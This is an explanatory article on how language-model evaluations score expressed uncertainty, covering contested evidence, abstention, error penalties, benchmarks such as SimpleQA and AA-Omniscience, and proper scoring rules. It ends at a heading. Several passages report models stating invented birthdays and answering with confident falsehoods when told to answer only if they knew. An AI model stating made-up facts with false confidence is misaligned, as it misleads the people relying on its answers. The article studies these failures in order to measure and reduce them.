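# Scoring expressed uncertainty in language-model evaluations when the evidence is contested

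## What does it mean for a model to express uncertainty about contested evidence?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text in reply to text. Developers and researchers test a model by giving it a fixed set of questions and marking its replies. Most of these tests have one correct answer per question, which works well for naming the capital of Australia but less well for describing the effect of a drug when trials of that drug disagree. In such cases the evidence is contested, meaning that competent experts or good studies disagree, or that a careful review finds the evidence too weak to settle the question. A reply that says the evidence is contested, instead of picking a side, is hard to mark.

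### How a model gets its score

Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines an evaluation as a test in which someone gives an AI system an input and applies grading logic to the output. In the simplest case, the grading logic compares the reply with an answer key, the correct answer stored with the question. Free-text replies rarely match the answer key exactly, so evaluators often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a good reply should meet.

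A grader then marks the answers. A few lines of code can check for an exact match. This is cheap and repeatable, but it fails valid answers that come in an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard for other graders, but they are slow and expensive. A common compromise is a model judge, a second language model instructed to grade the first one's replies. Finally, the evaluator turns the marks into a headline score, very often accuracy, the share of questions the model got right. A benchmark is a shared set of questions that many developers use in this way.

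Developers use these scores to compare versions of a model while they are still building it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, in practice, developers optimise for scores throughout this process, including when they choose the data, architecture and algorithm. Scores also influence which models are released to the public. If a marking scheme rewards confident guesses, later models will tend to guess.

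Evaluation designers have good reasons to exclude contested questions. Anthropic advises that two experts, working separately, should reach the same verdict on whether a reply passes. For OpenAI's SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required every question to have a "single, indisputable answer" and discarded any on which two annotators differed. Some conflicts still got through. For example, two well-known websites give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. When Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) revised the set in *SimpleQA Verified*, they checked 1,218 remaining questions for ambiguity and conflicting sources and removed 145. Excluding such questions makes sense for a test of what a model remembers, but it also means the test reveals little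 about what a model does when good sources conflict.

### An invented example

Take an invented case. Someone asks whether a certain supplement reduces migraine. Two small trials found that it does, and one larger trial found no effect. A systematic review, which is a study that gathers and weighs the existing trials by a fixed method, concludes "uncertain effect". Four models answer the question:

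- **A:** "Yes, it works."
- **B:** "Probably, about 60%."
- **C:** "The trials conflict, and the review calls the effect uncertain. A real benefit is about 60% likely."
- **D:** "It is hard to say; ask a doctor."

*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) draws 284 questions from 100 reviews by Cochrane, an international non-profit that synthesises medical evidence. Its benchmark, MedEvidence, allows five answers about a treatment's effect on an outcome: higher, lower, no difference, insufficient data and uncertain effect. "No difference" means that the reviewers found no significant difference. "Insufficient data" means that no study let them run the analysis. "Uncertain effect" means that they ran the analysis and still could not tell, so a model that takes it to mean the treatment doesn't work has misinterpreted the review.

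### Whose uncertainty is it?

A model may lack information that people have. If its training text contained none of the migraine trials, it has no basis for judging whether the supplement works, while a neurologist who has read the review knows how much the evidence shows. A better model, or the same model with a search engine, could have that information.

Reading more does not help when the evidence is weak or conflicting for everyone. The neurologist has seen all three trials and still cannot say whether the supplement works. Evidence can also be too weak to support a conclusion when no studies conflict. One MedEvidence question is about whether letting school contacts of people with Covid-19 attend with daily tests, instead of isolating for ten days, changed the rate of infection. It is based on a single study, and the reviewers called the result inconclusive because many staff test results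 were missing and the range of plausible effects was wide.

A single probability cannot distinguish these situations, since an ignorant model and a well-informed one may both answer "50%". *AutoDiscovery* (2025), a paper on automated scientific discovery, also represents how firm a model's belief is, by treating the belief as a distribution, a curve over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1. Equal evidence for and against a hypothesis should give a narrow curve around 0.5, and an absence of relevant evidence should give a wide one. If the curve starts out flat, with every probability equally plausible, its standard deviation (a measure of width) is about 0.29. After fifty equally weighty findings on each side, the usual updating rule for a beta distribution reduces it to about 0.05, while the centre stays at 0.5. Three trials of uneven quality would give a width somewhere in between.

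*Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) briefly describes the standard machine-learning distinction between aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from variability or noise in the data, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limits in a model's knowledge. The migraine question fits neither label comfortably. No model could resolve it by knowing the existing literature better, but the uncertainty isn't just noise either, because a fourth, larger trial might settle the question.

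A question can also be contested because experts disagree about it. This often happens when the evidence is weak, but either can occur without the other. Experts might all agree that the effect in the migraine review is uncertain because the evidence conflicts. They can also interpret the same good data differently. *AcuityBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the urgency of a patient's case, uses agreement among physicians to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, and notes that disagreement among them may reflect real uncertainty or several defensible judgments.

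*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) suggests that doctors can agree on what a good reply looks like even when the medicine is unsettled. HealthBench is a collection of medical conversations with criteria for marking the replies, and the physicians who applied those criteria disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Compared with conversations free of uncertainty, the odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation had missing context or ambiguous phrasing. They were almost unchanged when the medicine itself was ambiguous (odds ratio 1.01). This evidence is indirect, because the physicians were marking replies, not answering the medical questions themselves.

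### Abstention, hedge and dispute report

A model can respond to any of this by abstaining, which means declining to answer. The plainest way is to say "I don't know." D's reply also abstains, but more politely. It names no trial, gives no probability, and would fit any medical question equally well.

A hedge is wording that weakens a claim, such as "probably" or "it may be". B hedges and adds a credence, the probability it gives the claim. Someone who reads B's answer learns which way the model leans and roughly how strongly, but not why. The 60% could come from a close reading of three trials or from a vague memory that supplements sometimes work.

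C's answer contains the same credence, but it opens with a dispute report, a statement that the evidence or the experts disagree. C commits to more than B does, though people easily mistake a dispute report for a refusal to commit. C asserts that trials exist, that their results conflict, and that a review of them describes the effect as uncertain. Each of these claims could be wrong, and anyone with access to a medical library could check them.

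In one MedEvidence question, a model correctly reported that studies conflicted but drew the wrong conclusion. The question was whether surgical drainage changes how often pockets of lymph fluid form after an operation. DeepSeek V3 read the two relevant studies, reported that the evidence was conflicting and chose "uncertain effect". The correct answer was "no difference", because the Cochrane reviewers had pooled the results and found no significant difference. The two papers did report different findings, but DeepSeek V3 concluded from this that the effect was uncertain without weighing the results together, as a meta-analysis does.

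Some existing graders have no separate category for dispute reports. The instructions for a model judge in *Jagged Judges* (2026) define hedging as "opposing arguments, statements of uncertainty, or caveats", and list acknowledgments of opposing views among the examples. That may be harmless when the aim is to see how directly a model argues a position, but on the migraine question it would put B and C in the same category. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sorts replies into accurate responses, errors and abstentions, expressly for questions with a single right answer. C's opening sentence fits that scheme poorly when the stored answer is "yes", because it gives information without answering yes or no.

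### Settled questions and questions of value

Whether evidence is contested depends on the evidence itself and the views of relevant experts, not on public argument. The question of whether human emissions are warming the climate is settled because the evidence and the relevant experts agree, even though many people doubt it. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) includes in its instructions to models a confidence scale for climate claims that does not use opinion polls. The top level requires strong evidence and high consensus, and the bottom level is for inconclusive evidence and disagreement.

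On this scale, stronger evidence always comes with greater consensus, so no level naturally fits a claim like the migraine one, where experts may well agree that the evidence is inconclusive.

Saying that many people doubt a claim can be a bad answer to a question about the science, even if it is true of the public. A model that presents a settled question as if experts were divided commits false balance, and a scoring scheme that rewarded every mention of disagreement would encourage this.

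Disagreements about values are different again, and they matter here only as a contrast. Even if everyone accepted C's account of the supplement, people could still disagree about whether a public insurer should pay for a treatment with a 60% chance of working. No further trial would settle that, because the disagreement is about what the money is for. Fane and Surdeanu make a similar distinction in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* They argue that research on making models reflect a plurality of views has concentrated on subjective and preference-based tasks, although factual questions can also have several legitimate answers. Their dataset contains 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and the right answer to those claims depends on whose sources and authorities one recognises. These claims are similar to the migraine case, but a larger trial would not settle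 a dispute about authority.

### What the four answers would score

Answer A would get full marks if a benchmark's makers wrote the key after reading only the two small trials and stored "yes", but no marks if they waited for the review and stored "uncertain effect". The scores for the other three answers depend on the grader as well as the key.

| Answer | What it is | Key: "yes" | Key: "uncertain effect" |
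|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flat assertion | Full marks | No marks |
| B | Hedge with a credence | Usually full marks | Probably no marks |
| C | Dispute report with a credence | Anything from full marks to none | Full marks, unless the grader takes the 60% as the answer |
| D | Abstention | "Not attempted" | "Not attempted", or full marks from a lenient grader |

B scores as well as A if the key is "yes". Haas and colleagues' grading instructions accept a correct answer even if the model adds that it isn't sure. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) tells the judge to ignore linguistic cues, so "probably" doesn't affect B's score. But B is likely to be marked wrong if the key is "uncertain effect". When the MedEvidence annotators turned reviews into answers, they filed a qualified conclusion such as "X may reduce Y" under "lower", and by that convention "probably" counts as picking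 a side.

C is the hard one to mark. Haas and colleagues let a reply mention several candidate answers as long as it eventually commits to one as more likely; otherwise the grade is "not attempted". One judge could reasonably say that "about 60% likely" commits to "yes" and give full marks. Another could decide that the reply mostly describes a conflict and grade it "not attempted", which is worth zero on a benchmark that counts only accuracy. The judge in *Cortex* (2026) could also mark it incorrect, because its instructions class "incomplete" and "contradictory" replies that way.

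Under the same instructions in *Cortex*, a reply that is "too vague to make a factual claim" counts as not attempted, and D fits that description. But if the answer key is "uncertain effect", a generous judge may decide that "hard to say" means the same thing. D would then get full marks, the same as C, for a sentence with no evidence in it.

A rubric can separate them. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning*, mark medical replies from 1 to 5 on several aspects. Where a task involves competing interpretations, a reply earns a 5 for valid reasoning only if it explains why the evidence favours some over others "without overstating what can be concluded". D offers no reasoning to assess. C does better but falls short of a 5 because it never explains why it leans towards a benefit when the largest trial found none. Jiang and colleagues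 have not yet tested whether different raters would agree on such marks.

Kalai and colleagues call their division of responses into correct, incorrect and abstaining "deliberately simple", and would like evaluations to handle phrases such as "I would guess" as well. Scoring C requires more than that, because its 60% is a probability for a claim that nobody can yet verify, and its report of a conflict is a claim about the literature that needs to be checked separately. What mark should C get, and what would a grader compare it with?

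## Why do common benchmarks reward a guess over an admission of doubt?

Most benchmarks give one mark for a right answer and nothing for any other reply. A wrong answer therefore scores the same as "I don't know", so a model that guesses when unsure will on average outscore an equally knowledgeable model that admits its doubt. Kalai and colleagues, three of whom have worked at OpenAI, made this argument in a preprint in September 2025 and in *Nature* in April 2026. They use it to explain why hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, persist despite many attempts to eliminate them.

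### How training produces false answers

A language model first learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this stage produces some false answers even if the text contains no errors. Their proof compares writing true statements with labeling statements as valid or invalid. In the labeling task, half the statements are true and half are random false ones, and the label for each depends on the probability that the model gives it. The model's error rate in writing is at least twice its error rate in labeling, minus two correction terms. These terms are small when a question has many more wrong answers than right ones and when the model's probabilities roughly match its training text.

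So whatever makes true and false statements hard to tell apart also leads a model to write false ones. Models seldom misspell words, because spelling follows patterns. But a model can't work out a birthday it has never read, since birthdays are arbitrary. By the proof's estimate for such facts, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because they appear often in the training text.

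Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors. It could learn to abstain at this stage, but it often doesn't. OpenAI's preprint describes a test in which the researchers asked an open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave dates in January, June and July, although his birthday is in autumn.

### The arithmetic of a guess

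Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns 0, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero. For a stranger's birthday, the expected gain is about 1/365 of a point. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question, a blind guess earns 0.1 points on average, or 0.2 if the model can first rule out half the options.

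Kalai and colleagues prove that some guess always has a higher expected score than abstaining, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. This is because an abstention scores 0 under every possible answer key, while at least one answer must have some chance of matching the key.

The classic remedy is to subtract marks for errors. If a correct answer earns one mark and an error loses L marks, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L), a threshold that Kalai and colleagues call t.

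| Penalty L | Threshold t | Average score for a guess at p = 60% | Average score for a guess at p = 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An evaluator can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving 1 mark for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. With t = 0.75, a model that is 60% sure of its answer does better to abstain, which earns 0.75 marks rather than an expected 0.6. This scale is equivalent to the one with penalties, because subtracting t from every mark and dividing by 1 − t gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −t/(1 − t) for an error. Kalai and colleagues used the reward version in their experiment because they thought it was easier to understand.

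No single penalty L suits every question. A made-up expansion of an acronym does little harm, while a made-up capacity limit for a lift could do a great deal. OpenAI's published guidance ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but gives no numbers. The "net score" in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6 sets L = 1, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Kalai and colleagues consider this threshold better than the usual one of zero, but not right for every case.

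### What the popular benchmarks do

In mid-2025, Kalai and colleagues examined the ten evaluations behind four leading scoreboards. Nine gave essentially no credit for abstaining. MMLU-Pro and GPQA (a set of hard science questions) are multiple-choice exams with no "I don't know" option. The mathematics tests compare a final answer with the key. SWE-bench, which tests models on repairing real software, gives a faulty repair and an admission of uncertainty the same score. Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, also uses accuracy as its main measure, though it separately reports how well the models' stated confidence matches their results.

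The tenth, WildBench, gives a little credit for admitting doubt. It uses language models to score replies to real users' requests out of 10. A reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" would probably get 3 or 4, so a partly invented answer can still score higher.

Kalai and colleagues looked at only ten evaluations, but they chose them for their influence, and developers such as Google and OpenAI report many of them when they release a model. An error penalty would make more sense on some of the ten than on others. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, argues that an attempt that might fail is useful in programming, but that a model should never make up facts. That seems right, because a programmer can run a faulty fix and see it fail,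 while someone who reads a false birthday has no such warning.

### Two models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, shows how far accuracy can mislead. Wei and colleagues designed it to show whether models "know what they know", and its grader separates wrong answers from unattempted ones, but developers often report only its accuracy. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on it, o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-mini. They first gave the models the plain questions, then repeated the test with a note that only correct answers would earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

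| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini but makes almost four times as many errors. OpenAI had published a similar result in 2025, with accuracy of 24% for o4-mini and 22% for GPT-5-mini, and error rates of 75% and 26%. With instructions that errors carry no penalty, GPT-5-mini scores higher than o4-mini, so its lower score on the plain questions was due to caution rather than less knowledge.

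Most of that caution was justified. When told to guess, GPT-5-mini answered another 62% or so of the questions, but only roughly one in ten of those extra guesses was correct, so its share of right answers rose by 5.8 points.

A penalty of L = 1 reverses the ranking on the plain questions. GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. Each would have scored higher, at 0, by refusing every question.

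Some evaluators use a milder correction, the F-score. *HalluLens* (2025) describes it as the harmonic mean of the share of all questions the model got right and the share of its attempts that were right. A harmonic mean is an average that stays close to the lower figure. GPT-5-mini scores about 23 on this measure and o4-mini about 21, so the F-score also ranks the more careful model higher. Haas and colleagues report the F-score for SimpleQA Verified, their cleaned set of 1,000 questions. *Thomson* (2026) uses the same set and remarks that the F-score makes abstention "neither free nor fatal".

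The F-score still rewards many guesses. If a model attempts a share m of the questions and answers a share c of all the questions correctly, its F-score is 2c/(1 + m). One more guess therefore raises the score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current score. Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified at the benchmark's launch with a score of 55.6, so it would have gained from any guess with more than about a 28% chance of being right. The threshold can never exceed 50%, and it is lowest for the weakest models, which have the most questions to be unsure about.

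### Telling the model what an error costs

An open-rubric question tells the model how the evaluator will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Students usually have this information in an exam, but models usually don't, because evaluators apply any penalty only when they add up the marks.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether open rubrics would change which methods look worth adopting. In February 2026 they put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to four models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They then added a simple safeguard against hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice, independently, then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the first answer stands; otherwise, the reply becomes "I don't know".

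Kalai and colleagues scored each model with and without this check, first on the plain questions and then with the rubric attached. Each cell in their table below gives the score without the check, then the score with it.

| Model | Plain question, L = 0 (accuracy) | Plain question, L = 1 | Open rubric, L = 0 (accuracy) | Open rubric, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
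| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but it lowered all four models' accuracy, so a developer who wanted a high place on a leaderboard would leave it out. The difference between the first two columns gives the error rate, which fell from about 28% to 9% for Gemini 3 Pro and from about 44% to 14% for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro had the least favourable trade of the four, losing 10 right answers per hundred questions while avoiding 19 wrong ones. With a penalty of slightly more than half a mark per error, the check would have raised every model's score.

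With an open rubric, the check raised scores at every penalty tested, including L = 3 and L = 9. At those two penalties, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to abstain every time. With one exception, they abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. A model that keeps answering after reading that an error loses nine marks is clearly overconfident, and evaluators can observe this only if they state the penalty.

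The experiment, though, combines two changes with different effects. When errors lost a mark, the check improved scores even if the models weren't told about the penalty. On the plain questions, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. Stating the rubric in a few added sentences mainly helped the models without the check, raising GPT-5 from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4 from 0.02 to 0.22.

Under the open rubric, abstaining is pointless at L = 0 because errors carry no penalty. Kalai and colleagues therefore used a different check for that setting, in which the model picks the better of its two answers. The accuracy gains of one or two points there come from choosing between answers, not from admitting doubt. This fits their view that a good model should guess when the instructions call for it and hold back when they don't. The gains don't show that a model can abstain without lowering its score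 on an accuracy leaderboard.

Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest example of why evaluators should state the rubric. Its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was instructed to guess, so the lower score had understated what it could recall by nine percentage points.

Kalai and colleagues call the experiment "stylized". It covers one benchmark and one safeguard, and they did not tune the models or equalise their costs, so it provides little evidence about which of the four models is most reliable.

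### AA-Omniscience

The best-known benchmark that subtracts for errors comes from Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, wrote 6,000 questions on 42 topics, from law to software engineering, with the help of an automated question writer. A model judge sorts the answers into right (c), partly right (p), wrong (i) and abstained (a). The score is

100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

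This is the L = 1 scheme on a scale from −100 to 100. A partly right answer, such as "25" when the correct answer is 24.8, scores zero, the same as an abstention.

The prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly, but not by how much, so the rubric is only partly open. A model that is 40% sure should abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer, L, is 1, but guess if L is 0.5, a milder penalty that Jackson and colleagues suggest for a later version. The prompt doesn't specify which penalty applies.

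When the benchmark launched in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, although GPT-5 and Grok 4 were more accurate, at 39% against its 36%. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right. It was 81% for GPT-5 and 64% for Grok 4. A program that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this as a weakness of the formula, but even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions.

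Scores have risen quickly since then. By March 2026 the best score was 33, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026 the company moved to a new set of 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy or that it had made public, and corrected others that were ambiguous or wrong. In the latest results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%, so a model that refused every question would now be far behind. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, but the new questions lowered most models' scores, so an easier test can't explain the rise.

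A highly accurate model may still give wrong answers more often than it abstains. Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy of 79% and net score of 67 imply that it got about 12% of the questions wrong, which is more than half of those it failed to answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, and LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest, at 8%. OpenAI's 2025 article gives a reason why a small model can do well on this measure. A small model that has learned no Māori can answer "I don't know", while one that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct.

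Artificial Analysis also publishes an overall ranking, the Intelligence Index, in which the penalty nearly disappears. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives AA-Omniscience 15% of the index but doesn't use the net score. Instead, accuracy counts for 10% and the hallucination rate, inverted so that a lower rate scores higher, counts for 5%.

This split can lower a model's index score when the model improves. Suppose a model gives 79 right answers and 12 wrong ones, and abstains on 9 questions. If it turns one abstention into a right answer, the gain in accuracy adds 0.1 points to the index. But its hallucination rate rises, because its 12 errors are now out of 20 missed questions instead of 21, and that lowers the index by about 0.14 points. The index score falls overall, while the net score would have risen from 67 to 68.

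### Where this leaves contested evidence

Kalai and colleagues concede that open rubrics suit exams better than conversations. Real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test without an open rubric is closer to ordinary use. Such a test could also measure whether the model can judge for itself how much harm an error would do, which a test with an open rubric doesn't measure. Scoring that judgment would require putting numbers on the harms, which Kalai and colleagues admit is hard.

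No value of L solves the problem of contested evidence. All of these tests use questions to which somebody knows the answer. Jackson and colleagues, for example, threw out a question about how much copper a mine would produce at a certain price because it was ambiguous. A model that abstains on such a test lacks a fact that others have, whereas nobody knows the answer in the migraine example.

Suppose an evaluator asks whether the supplement reduces migraine and attaches an open rubric. A model that is 60% sure the key is "yes" should answer "yes" if L = 1 and "I don't know" if L = 3. In either case, adding that the trials conflict would not raise its score. "I don't know" would also be a little misleading, since the model knows what the trials found and what the review concluded.

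Jackson and colleagues' instructions to their judge include an example question about who first proposed a certain thought experiment in philosophy. The correct answer is Carl Ginet. A reply counts as not attempted if it disclaims knowing the answer but lists Alvin Goldman and Carl Ginet as possibilities. That is fair for a question with a known answer, but the same approach could give answer C, which reports the dispute, the same score as answer D, which abstains.

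C can also do worse than D. If judges mark C right 40% of the time, not attempted 40% and wrong 20%, its average score is 0.2 at L = 1, −0.2 at L = 3 and −1.4 at L = 9, while D always gets 0. A heavier penalty, meant to discourage bluffing, would also train a model to avoid any informative answer that a judge might misread.

The consistency check can also miss conflicts in the evidence. If a model answers "yes" once and "no effect" once, the check replaces both with "I don't know", though the two answers may reflect a real split in the trials. If the model reports the conflict both times, the check leaves the answer unchanged, but the grader still has no category for it.

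An evaluator can avoid all this by making doubt the correct answer. Kalai and colleagues mention one benchmark that does this, a social bias test called BBQ. In one of its questions, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that it doesn't know. A model that picks a suspect scores zero, so the benchmark doesn't need a penalty for wrong answers. MedEvidence, the benchmark built from Cochrane reviews, does much the same on questions where the correct answer is "uncertain effect". The answer key is easy to write for BBQ because any reader can see that the story gives no clue. For the migraine question, someone first has to read the trials and judge how much they show, and two careful reviewers may disagree.

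## Which scoring rules reward honest stated probabilities?

Under an error penalty, a model that is 60% sure and one that is 95% sure may both answer "yes" and get the same mark. To learn how sure a model is, an evaluator can ask it for a probability and score that instead. The evaluator must then find a formula under which the model does best by stating its true credence.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if no stated probability has a better expected score than the true probability, and strictly proper if every other probability has a worse expected score. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2007 paper by Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery for the idea.

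Some sensible-looking formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the score is 1 minus the distance between the stated probability and the truth, where the truth is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If the claim is 60% likely to be true, stating 60% scores 0.52 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.60.

### The Brier score

Squaring the distance between the stated probability and the outcome removes the incentive to exaggerate. The squared rule is called the Brier score, after Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier wrote that meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to verify forecasts, partly because they could not agree on a scale of goodness.

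Write q for the model's credence, p for the probability it states, and o for the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The score is

1 − (p − o)²

Most papers report the squared distance alone, for which lower is better. Subtracting it from 1 makes higher better.

The claim is true with probability q, and the score is then 1 − (1 − p)². It is false with probability 1 − q, and the score is then 1 − p². The expected score is therefore

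q[1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term depends on what the model states. It is zero when p = q and lowers the score for any other p, so the model scores best by honestly stating q. The middle term, q(1 − q), is the unavoidable loss from being uncertain, and it is largest at q = 0.5.

Suppose 60% is the right credence for the migraine claim. A's flat "yes" amounts to stating 100%, while B and C state 60%. D gives no number, but an evaluator might reasonably treat "hard to say" as 50%.

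| Answer | Stated probability | Score if the supplement works | Score if it doesn't | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 60% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| D | 50% | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Answer A receives a large penalty for false certainty, but answer D scores only 0.01 worse than one based on a reading of three trials. At that difference, an evaluator would need nearly 400 independent claims of this kind before the average difference reached twice its standard error.

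This defect matters less when evidence is strong. If the right credence were 90%, answering 50% would worsen the expected score by 0.16. But on contested questions the right credence will often be near 50%, so answering 50% by default scores nearly as well as a considered estimate. B and C also tie, because the formula uses only the 60% and ignores C's report that the trials conflict.

### What a confident error costs

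The logarithmic score is also proper. Its penalty is −ln(p) if the claim is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false, where ln is the natural logarithm. The two rules differ most when a model is confident and wrong.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty if true | Brier penalty if false | Log penalty if true | Log penalty if false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
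| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |

The Brier score penalizes a false claim at 99% almost as much as one at 100%, but the logarithmic score gives the claim at 100% an infinite penalty, which ruins the average for the whole test however good the other answers were. That severity may suit a setting where the difference between 99% and 99.9% matters, such as estimating the risk of a fatal drug reaction, but it is a problem for language models, whose stated probabilities are often 100%. One remedy is to cap the penalty, and Damani and colleagues mention earlier work that trained models on a clipped logarithmic score.

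Neither rule does much to discourage a noncommittal answer of 50%. At a credence of 60%, the expected logarithmic penalty is 0.67 for stating 60% and 0.69 for stating 50%.

### Calibration and discrimination

Evaluators usually ask a language model for the probability that its own answer is right, so o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They often report two other measures alongside the Brier score or instead of it.

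Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often the model is right at that confidence. To measure it, an evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, for example 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. The expected calibration error is

Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of the bin's answers that are right, and conf_b is the bin's average confidence. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% and ten at 60%, and six in each group are right. The gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.3 in the first group and 0 in the second, so the calibration error is 0.15.

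Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every confidence threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

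A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Here are four invented models, each of which gets 60% of its answers right:

| What the model states | Calibration error | AUROC | Average Brier-based score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Always 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| 90% on half the questions and 30% on the rest, and right at those rates | 0 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
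| 60% whenever it is right, 50% whenever it is wrong | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The second model always states its average accuracy, 60%, as its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. But its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to check. The fourth model is badly calibrated, but a user who noticed the pattern in its confidence could pick out every error. The Brier score depends on both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, which is a good reason to report it.

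Some real models behave like the second model. Damani and colleagues tested one that stated 85–100% confidence on almost everything. It appeared well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, because it happened to be right about 90% of the time. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) show two calibration plots from their own tests in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Calibration in Large Language Model Long-Form Question Answering*. The calibration error is lower in the plot where confidence has no meaningful relationship with correctness than in the one where confidence rises with correctness. They recommend never reporting calibration error alone.

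Calibration also depends on which questions are asked. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) points out that a model can be perfectly calibrated on a whole benchmark but far off on any part of it, such as one topic or difficulty level. A low calibration error on settled facts is therefore weak evidence that the same model's 60% probability for a claim about a disputed drug is reliable.

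### Three ways to read a model's confidence

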